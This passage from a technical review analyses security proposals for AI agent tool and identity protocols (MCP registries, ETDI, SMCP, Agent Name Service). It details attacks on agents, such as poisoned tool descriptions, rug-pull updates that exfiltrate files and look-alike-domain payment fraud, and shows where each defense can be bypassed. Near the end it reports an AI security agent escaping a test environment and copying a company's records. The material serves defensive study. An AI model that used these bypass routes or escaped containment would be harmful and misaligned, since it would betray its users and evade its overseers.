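The registry should stop the Data Aggregator attack if agents use its description of the tool and ignore the server's. In ordinary MCP, however, the client gets its definitions from the server. Narajala and colleagues say an agent can compare what a server advertises with its registered entry, but they don't require this step in the request. Without this comparison, the agent could log in, pass the policy check, receive a valid credential and still read the insider's text.

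The second scenario is harder for the registry to defend against because the attacker is the administrator it relies on for security. Among the limitations, the authors write that "we are assuming we always have a trusted administrator". The only safeguard they offer against a rogue administrator is a two-person review, which they mention as one possible way to approve a registration.

That review would help, because the rogue administrator would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. An honest reviewer would have good reason to object to a request for access to every repository. But the reviewer has to examine the scanner itself, since the attacker wrote everything in its entry. The authors do suggest code scans and ownership checks as part of the approval process.

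The review would also have to cover later edits and changes to access policies, but the paper does not specify whether it does. Otherwise an administrator could get a harmless scanner approved and then single-handedly change its address to a malicious server's. The logs would record the change, but perhaps nobody would look at them until the backdoors were in place.

The trust score would not help much against either attack, because it reflects how well a tool is maintained. It is based on how current the tool's version is, how serious the known vulnerabilities in its components are, and how promptly its vendor fixes them. A new malicious scanner built from up-to-date components could score as well as the summarizer.

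The paper also gives no formula for the trust score of 92. It lists the implementation of a measurable trust score among its contributions, but leaves the algorithm and its weights to future work, along with simulated squatting attacks by outsiders and insiders. It therefore gives no figures for how many malicious tools the registry would block or how much delay its checks would add.

### How ETDI checks a tool definition

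A company can run a registry for its own agents, but someone who installs tools at home has no administrator to approve them. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) put the main checks in the MCP client instead. Each provider signs the whole tool definition with a private key and makes a public key available so that clients can check the signature. The signed definition includes the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature.

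The client also uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of content. In practice, any change to the content produces a different hash. The paper's simplified code runs when a client first meets a tool or receives an update:

1. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks for a version of the tool that the user has already approved. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
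3. If the version number is the same, it compares the hash of the definition with the stored one. If they differ, it logs tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
4. If the version is older than the approved one, it logs a warning. The code leaves it to local policy whether to allow, warn about or block the tool.
5. If the version is newer, it asks for a new approval.
6. If the user has not refused, it stores the version, hash and permissions for next time.

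In the fourth step, the code as written continues after the warning, accepts the older version and records it as approved without asking the user. An attacker who controls a server could therefore offer an old version with a known flaw, and the provider's signature on it would still be valid. Blocking older versions by default would prevent this.

As with Agent Cards, the first step works only if the client gets the provider's public key from somewhere other than the tool itself. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the host application, keeping them in a trusted registry, or using certificates.

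### Permissions and chains of calls

The paper adds OAuth, the common standard for access tokens, to this design. An identity provider, a service that vouches for registered parties, issues a signed token tied to one tool, one version and a set of scopes. Scopes are named permissions, such as reading files. The client checks who issued the token and compares the version and scopes with those the user approved. If a tool's provider proves malicious, the identity provider can revoke its tokens, so users don't each have to find and remove the tool.

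A separate policy engine can then permit or deny each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the target and circumstances such as the user's department, the time and the stated purpose. For example, it might let a document tool open an annual report for someone in finance but not for a contractor.

Bhatt and colleagues also propose limits on chains of tool calls. The client would record which tool called which, and a policy would list permitted pairs, cap chain length and call rate, and block loops. The policy would also block a tool with few permissions from using a more powerful one to get around its own limits.

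This could stop some attacks that pass every signature check, but the rules have to match how agents work. In the currency converter attack, for example, the model calls each tool in turn, so the tools don't call one another. A rule about which tool called which would miss the attack unless the software also tracked the order of the model's calls and where the data went.

### The Daily Wallpaper rug pull

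In a rug pull, someone changes a tool for the worse after the user has approved it. MCP is vulnerable to this because, according to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post, most clients assume that a user who installs a server trusts it.

The ETDI paper's example is a tool called Daily Wallpaper. Version 1.0 downloads a picture and sets it as the desktop background, and the user allows it to access the internet and change the wallpaper. Weeks later the provider, or an attacker who has broken into the server, leaves the version number at 1.0 but changes the program so that it also searches the user's Documents folder for financial keywords and uploads the matching files.

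Whether ETDI catches this depends on what else changes:

| Change to Daily Wallpaper | What the client finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases version 1.1, which asks for access to files | A valid signature and a new version | The client asks the user again |
| An intruder edits the definition without the provider's key | An invalid signature | The client rejects the tool |
| The provider edits and re-signs the definition but keeps the number 1.0 | A valid signature and a different hash | The client asks the user again |
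| Someone changes only the program behind the definition | A valid signature, the same version and the same hash | The tool runs |

The last row is the paper's own example of the attack. The tool's name, description, permissions and version number stay the same, so the client has no change to show the user and ETDI's basic checks don't detect the attack.

Bhatt and colleagues offer a partial answer. A tool's definition can include a hash of its API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. A provider who changes the contract has to issue a new version. But this does not catch the change in Daily Wallpaper, because the contract does not describe what the tool does between request and reply. The theft happens there, while the request and reply stay the same as before.

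According to ETDI's documentation on rug pulls, the hash "ideally" also covers the tool's code. This could work for a program on the user's own machine, because the client can hash the file before running it. It can't work the same way for a remote service, because the client never receives the code and a dishonest provider could send the old hash while running new code.

According to the same documentation, permission checks will block altered code that exceeds its approved scopes. This works if the code must go through an outside service that checks the token. But if Daily Wallpaper runs as an ordinary program under the user's account, it can open the Documents folder through the operating system, bypassing the MCP client and the policy engine. A sandbox that denies the program access to that folder would stop it, with or without ETDI.

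A diagram in ETDI's design document shows the identity provider comparing a token with the tool's "actual behavior" and reporting a violation. But an identity provider issues tokens and does not normally see what a program does with someone's files. The text below the diagram limits this claim to cases where the client or identity provider can check the operation against the scopes.

Signatures also would not help if Daily Wallpaper's own provider had planned the theft from the start. Revocation helps only after someone has discovered the theft.

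### Stated limits and the code release

The ETDI paper acknowledges some of these limits. ETDI assumes that the user and the host application are trustworthy. Its policy checks work only if MCP clients and servers send every relevant action through them, so the paper calls for certification or audits of those components. It also lists delays, the work of managing keys and policies, and the need for many providers to adopt the system. For future work, it suggests automatically comparing a tool's behavior with its declared permissions, which is the check needed for Daily Wallpaper.

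If harmless updates keep producing approval requests, users may accept them without reading, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

The ETDI code release, a modified version of MCP's Python development kit, shows that the design can be built. Developers can add ETDI to a tool with a few settings, and existing MCP clients and servers still work. Of the package's three security levels, the recommended middle one verifies OAuth tokens and detects changes, but only the strict level enforces signatures on individual requests and refuses all unverified tools. The release includes automated tests and example programs, and ETDI's *Tool Poisoning Attack Prevention* explains how to set up a demonstration of the impersonation attack. None of this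 measures how often ETDI stops attacks or blocks harmless updates.

A developer could easily lose part of the protection by copying the quick-start client, which approves every verified tool automatically without asking the user. This is convenient for a demonstration, but it treats a valid signature as the user's consent, so a new version of a malicious tool could pass without review.

### Has MCP adopted anything similar?

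MCP has not adopted ETDI. In the ETDI paper, a server can announce its support for ETDI during the opening handshake with the client, but MCP's July 2026 release removed this handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers would therefore need another way to announce support. One candidate is the optional discovery call described in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In March 2026 the project had five open proposals for new labels on tools or closely related features, including one named "trustedHint" and another, from GitHub and OpenAI, on trust and sensitivity. These labels could help a client decide when to ask for confirmation, but only if the client trusts the server that supplies them.

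Outside the standard, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* uses part of the same idea. It calculates a fingerprint of each tool's description and input format and compares later versions with a stored baseline. This method needs no signature, so a company can use it with providers that don't use ETDI. It would detect the edit to Data Aggregator if the company had recorded the original description. Like ETDI's hash, it would not detect the change to Daily Wallpaper's code.

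### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to decide which servers, and which of their tools, an agent may use. The server publishes a short signed document that states its identity and the highest sensitivity of data it may handle. Before the agent uses the server, the host checks that it trusts the signer, that the signer may approve that level, and that the level is high enough for the task. If the document names particular web hosts, the server must be on one of them.

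The host also keeps a fixed list of permitted tools for each server. The list might allow an agent to search Gmail and write drafts but not delete messages. If a planted instruction causes the model to call a deletion tool, the host blocks the call before sending anything. ETDI can achieve a similar result with its policy engine, but here the list is central to the design.

Metere reports that all 48 automated tests passed. In a larger test, Llama 3.2, a small open language model, generated 27,025 different tool names intended to get past the list, using tricks such as extra spaces, look-alike letters and added commands. The host denied all of these names and sent nothing over the network. It also denied all 14,378 forged documents.

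These results are less impressive than their size suggests. The host accepts only exact matches, so any other name should fail, and the model had no key to sign a forgery with. The tests mainly rule out programming mistakes, such as removing spaces before comparing names. That is still useful, because earlier testing had found a weakness in how the software tied documents to particular hosts, which Metere fixed.

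The software also passed a live test against Google's Gmail server, allowing one permitted call and blocking one forbidden call. But Google does not publish the signed document that the proposal calls for, and for such servers the software relies on a locally signed extension and skips the check of the server's document. The live test is therefore stronger evidence for the list of tools than for the new form of server identification.

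Metere says the system does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, or detect changes after approval. A separate monitor would have to do that. The signed document does not cover tool descriptions either, so the insider's edit to Data Aggregator would pass if the tool kept its name. ETDI would catch that edit. However, Metere's proposal has gone further in the standards process, where the Model Context Protocol's security group lists it as a draft.

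### SMCP

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a broader redesign, the Secure Model Context Protocol. They write that no dedicated protocol-level security enhancement for MCP exists yet, overlooking ETDI. Neither their paper nor Metere's cites ETDI, so these later proposals do not directly address its arguments.

SMCP resembles the 2025 registry but covers more. Users, agents, servers, models and datasets each register and receive a 32-character identity code. Both sides of a connection prove their identities. Each request carries a record of the user who started the task, the agents that passed it on, the risk level and the data's sensitivity. A policy engine can allow the request, deny it, or allow it on conditions such as hiding personal details. The record of earlier agents addresses a weakness in A2A, where each agent can identify only its immediate caller.

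To counter rug pulls, SMCP relies on the registry's history of versions and their origins. Hou and colleagues say that this prevents undetected malicious updates, but the history contains only changes that somebody reports or detects. The registry stores a hash of an agent's code or model, whereas for an MCP server it stores the operator, a description of what the server offers and a sensitivity level. A provider could therefore change the code behind Daily Wallpaper without altering any of these entries.

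The paper tests SMCP with one worked example and a table that matches 26 risks to SMCP's defenses. It reports no attempts to attack a running system, and reference implementations are still among its near-term goals.

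## How can one agent find another and verify its identity?

A company can list the agents and tools it already uses, but its agents may also have to deal with unfamiliar ones, such as a supplier's invoicing agent. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed directory for such cases. Huang and Narajala presented the first design in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* in May 2025, with Habler and Akram Sheriff of Cisco as co-authors. A second version followed in April 2026. Both versions let an agent check who registered another agent, but not whether that agent is competent or honest.

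### Why DNS was not enough

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. Huang and colleagues argue that agents also need to know who runs the agent at an address, what it can do and whether its registration is still valid. An extension called DNS-Based Service Discovery can list services, such as the printers on an office network, but it does not verify who runs them.

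Websites already use certificates to prove that a server controls its domain name, and these certificates are more useful than the argument implies. The second version of ANS builds directly on them.

### How an agent registers

In the first design, a registration authority checks applicants and a certificate authority issues certificates to those that pass. A registry stores each agent's capabilities, certificate and registration dates. Protocol adapters convert descriptions written for A2A, MCP or IBM's Agent Communication Protocol into the registry's format. They do not translate live conversations, so an A2A agent can find an MCP tool through ANS but still needs to support MCP or use a gateway.

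Registration takes four steps:

1. The agent sends its name, capabilities and protocol details, along with a request for a certificate.
2. The registration authority checks the applicant's identity and details, either automatically or through human review.
3. The certificate authority issues the certificate.
4. The registry stores the certificate and the agent's details.

The agent has to apply for renewal before its certificate expires, and the registration authority then checks the agent again. If someone steals the agent's private key, the authorities revoke the certificate and remove or flag the agent's entry. Other agents can learn of the revocation from a published list of revoked certificates or an online status service.

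The second step matters most because a certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. Huang and colleagues suggest verifying the applicant's domain and organization but set no minimum standard for doing so.

### Looking up a translation agent

The paper's example of a name is `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a2a | The protocol the agent uses |
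| textProcessor | The agent's identifier |
| DocumentTranslation | Its main capability |
| AcmeCorp | Its provider |
| v2.1 | Its version |
| hipaa | Extra information from the provider, here apparently a reference to the US health privacy law |

Suppose a hospital's agent looks up this name to have a patient's records translated:

1. The ANS service splits the name into its parts.
2. It searches the registry for agents with the same protocol, identifier, capability and provider. If it finds none, it returns an error.
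3. If several versions match, it sorts them from newest to oldest and picks the first one in the range that the hospital's agent accepts.
4. It fetches that agent's record, which includes the registry's signature and the agent's certificate.
5. It checks the signature with the registry's public key, traces the certificate back to a trusted certificate authority and confirms that nobody has revoked it.
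6. If everything passes, it returns the address, and the two agents communicate directly over A2A.

By default, the hospital's agent can reuse the result for five minutes. If the authorities revoke AcmeCorp's certificate during that time, the agent could keep trusting the old result unless it checks the certificate again when it connects.

The details contain some mistakes. The search in step 2 ignores the "hipaa" label, so the hospital could ask for that edition and get one without the label. Even a matching label would not prove that AcmeCorp complies with the law, because providers write their own labels. The version number 2.1 does not fit the paper's format, which requires three numbers, such as 2.1.0. The registry must also send a time limit with each result, but its reply format has no field for one. These mistakes are easy to fix, and a working system would probably have exposed them.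 The paper lists building and evaluating a prototype as future work.

### Can ANS show what an agent is able to do?

AcmeCorp's certificate does not show that its translations are accurate or that it won't keep a copy of the patient's records. Huang and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs and test questions to check an agent's capabilities.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the paper's example, an agent proves that it has access to a database of patient information without revealing any of the data. This could work for statements with an exact mathematical form, such as "this agent holds a valid key to the database", but "this agent translates medical records well" has no such form. The sample configuration requires a proof that the agent "has" a capability, but the authors do not define how to calculate that. If it only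 means that someone signed a credential listing the capability, the proof shows that the credential exists, and whoever checks it still has to trust the signer. The authors list zero-knowledge proofs for advertising capabilities as a subject for future research.

Test questions are more practical. For example, the registry sends a sentiment-analysis agent a text already labeled positive, negative or neutral and checks the agent's answer against the label. It can repeat the test at intervals or after a code change, and it keeps a history of the results.

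One question shows very little, because an agent that guesses among three answers will be right a third of the time. It would guess ten in a row correctly only about once in 59,000 attempts, so a short test can expose an agent with no ability. Measuring accuracy takes more questions. With 100 questions, the measured accuracy of an agent that is right 90% of the time would typically fall within about six percentage points of the true figure. Another proposed check compares the agent's stated confidence with its claimed accuracy, but the agent supplies both numbers.

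A dishonest agent could recognize the test and answer carefully, or pass the questions to a better model. Translation is also harder to grade than sentiment, because a sentence can have many correct translations. An agent could also translate very well and still steal the records.

A verified agent also needs limits on what it may do. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the same month, covers access control. Habler is one of its ten authors.

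### Finding an agent whose name is unknown

An ANS lookup starts with the agent's full name, and the optional capability filters only narrow the results. This limits discovery by capability, which Huang and colleagues present as a main advantage of ANS over DNS. The lookup can find a newer version of an agent the hospital already knows. But if the hospital wants any good document translator and has never heard of AcmeCorp, it has no name to look up.

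The registry stores the information a search would need, so someone could build a search service on top of it. That service would have to decide which of many translators to list first, and providers would have an incentive to exaggerate their abilities.

### Threats, governance and scale

The authors use MAESTRO to analyze four threats to ANS:

- **Impersonation.** An attacker poses as a registered agent. Certificates should prevent this as long as the agent's private key stays secret and the other side checks the certificate.
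- **Registry poisoning.** An attacker inserts false capabilities or addresses. The registry's signature exposes changes made after signing, but if the registration authority accepts false details, the registry will sign those too.
- **Interception.** An attacker alters messages on their way. Signatures expose the changes.
- **Denial of service.** An attacker floods the registry with requests. The authors recommend rate limits and spreading the service over many machines.

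Their list omits a properly registered agent that sends harmful instructions, such as a translator that returns a document containing a prompt injection.

The authors also warn that lookups can reveal a company's plans, for example if its agents suddenly start searching for merger lawyers. They suggest cryptographic methods that hide from the registry what an agent is looking up. But they want the registry to analyze queries and block suspicious ones, which is much harder when the queries are hidden.

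Governance is a larger problem, because someone has to decide who may use a name such as AcmeCorp, settle disputes and stop people from registering other companies' names. The paper suggests a body similar to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, but leaves its rules and funding for later.

They also want ANS to handle billions of agents. They compare a central database, several distributed designs, a blockchain and a federation of separate registries, rating each as low, medium or high on qualities such as speed and cost. A central database is fast and simple, but one failure could stop every lookup. A blockchain is hard to alter but slow and expensive. They did not base the ratings on measurements, and they leave performance tests to future work.

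### What version 2 changed

In April 2026, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues redesigned the system in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. Scott Courtney works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names. His coauthors are the four people who wrote the first paper, including Habler.

The draft begins with an example in which a company's payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has a look-alike domain with a valid web certificate, as in Agent Card spoofing, so the payment agent cannot tell the fake supplier from the real one.

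In version 2, every agent's name contains a domain, as in `ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com`. It drops the capability, provider and extra label from the name and lists the protocol separately. To register an agent, its operator has to place a value chosen by the registration authority in the domain's DNS records or on its web server, which normally only someone in control of the domain can do. Using domains avoids most of the need for a new naming body, because the owner of example.com already controls every name under it.

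Each agent now has two certificates. An ordinary web certificate covers the domain and stays the same when the software changes. An identity certificate covers one version of the agent and must come from a private certificate authority, because industry rules bar public ones from putting `ans://` names in web certificates.

The registration authority also records each registration, renewal and revocation in a public transparency log. It can add entries to the log but cannot remove them unnoticed. The log calculates a hash of each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the hashes needed to recalculate the final one. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

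A client can choose how much to check:

- **Bronze:** the web certificate.
- **Silver:** also a fingerprint of that certificate in the domain's DNS records, which must carry digital signatures.
- **Gold:** also the transparency log.

Even the Gold level does not stop the $50,000 fraud by itself. The attacker controls the look-alike domain, so they can pass the domain check, get both certificates and appear in the log. To catch the fraud, the payment agent needs to know the supplier's real domain beforehand or check which organization is behind the new one. The draft supports company identification numbers and certificates that name an organization, but both are optional. The real supplier could still notice the fake if someone there watches the log for similar names.

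Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company may run both the registration authority and the log, so an attacker who takes over that company's systems could forge entries. The main remedy is to publish the log's final hash regularly on an outside ledger. This makes it hard to backdate or rewrite entries, but it does not prevent new false registrations.

Version 2 leaves search to independent services that read the published registrations and build their own indexes. This is a more realistic approach, though the services still have to judge which agents are good. Scale remains a concern. The draft sets a threshold of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority. At that rate, one authority would need about 114 years to register a billion agents once, and every software change requires another registration. Many authorities would have to share the work, or each would have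 to run much faster.

### Code that changes after an audit

The draft's other motivating example is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate remains valid even though the supplier no longer runs the software that was audited. ETDI has the same problem with remote code.

Version 2 requires a new version number, registration and identity certificate for every change. If the supplier follows the rule, a customer can see that the audit covered version 1.0.0 and that the current version is 1.1.0. If the supplier changes the code without registering the change, the old entry stays in place. A monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but it does not inspect the running code. Courtney and colleagues therefore say their system proves which version somebody declared and when.

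Even an honest update can leave doubt about which version of a supplier's agent is answering. The old and new versions may both remain active, and they share one web certificate. When a customer's agent connects, the supplier's agent presents that certificate, whose fingerprint can match the log entries for both versions. The check therefore confirms only the domain.

The Linux Foundation (2026) went further in June, saying that users could verify whether an agent's code and history "remain authentic and unchanged". The April draft does not support this claim for running code. It lists trusted execution environments as future work. This protected hardware can sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded, which would expose an unannounced change, but someone would still have to judge whether the program is safe.

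### Adoption and standards status

GoDaddy has done much of the work to implement ANS. In November 2025 it opened an API that let developers test registration, search and renewal. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names* also reports that GoDaddy launched its ANS Registry for checking that agents are authentic.

GoDaddy said at the Open Source Summit North America that it intended to submit an ANS implementation to the Linux Foundation, according to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*. On 23 June 2026 the foundation announced that it intended to launch the project. On 10 November it made ANS an official project with a technical steering committee, seven specification documents and eleven supporting organizations. A directory from AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can already verify ANS identities.

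Support from large companies does not show that the system is ready for payments. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography in the reference implementation. Agent Name Service's own website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as drafts and says applications have to decide what a verified agent may do.

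ANS is not a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The version 2 document from Courtney and colleagues is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and no IETF group had adopted it. The April revision was set to expire on 15 October 2026. The Linux Foundation project now develops the specification.

The IETF has started its own work on finding agents. According to its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), a new working group will consider building on DNS but will leave out identity management, trust evaluation and searches across the wider internet, which are the hardest parts of what ANS set out to do. At a July planning meeting, one participant, Eric Rescorla, objected that the group would solve "the problem that is really easy" and had no plan for anything difficult (IETF, 2026). Still,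 a narrow standard for finding an agent at a known domain would be useful, and ANS could add identity checks to it.

### DNS-AID and AID

DNS-AID (DNS for AI Discovery) came from Infoblox, a network company, and became a Linux Foundation project on 27 May 2026. A domain's owner publishes DNS records that clients use to locate and connect to the domain's agents, without a central registry. The Linux Foundation (2026) includes verification among DNS-AID's purposes, but Infoblox (2026) and GoDaddy distinguish the two systems more clearly in a joint announcement, saying that DNS-AID finds agents and ANS names and verifies them. Both sets of records can coexist under one domain.

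Nemethi's *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (2026) is a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name. It also uses a DNS record to give an agent's address and protocol, but adds a test in which the agent's server signs a message to prove that it holds a particular private key.

| System | Whom the client has to trust | What the client can verify |
|---|---|---|
| ANS v1 | The registration authority, certificate authority and registry | That the authority approved this agent's name and that the record is unaltered |
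| ANS v2 | The domain's owner, the certificate authorities and, for full checks, the registration authority and log operator | Control of the domain, and which versions the operator registered and when |
| DNS-AID | The domain's owner and DNS | That the address came from the domain's records, if they are signed |
| AID | The domain's owner and DNS | The address, and that the server holds the expected key |

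DNS-AID and AID are simpler because they need no registration authority, and they may be enough for a company that already knows its supplier's domain. However, they lack the public version history that ANS v2 offers. None of the four systems lets a client verify that a domain's owner is honest.

They also work only with agents that take part. On 30 October 2026 an AI security agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and copied records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. CircleID reports that WorkOS could not identify the agent's owner until the researcher came forward. An ANS certificate could have named the owner, but only if the agent had one and presented it. The sales tool could have refused any agent without a certificate, but an intruder that uses a stolen employee login may never reach that check.
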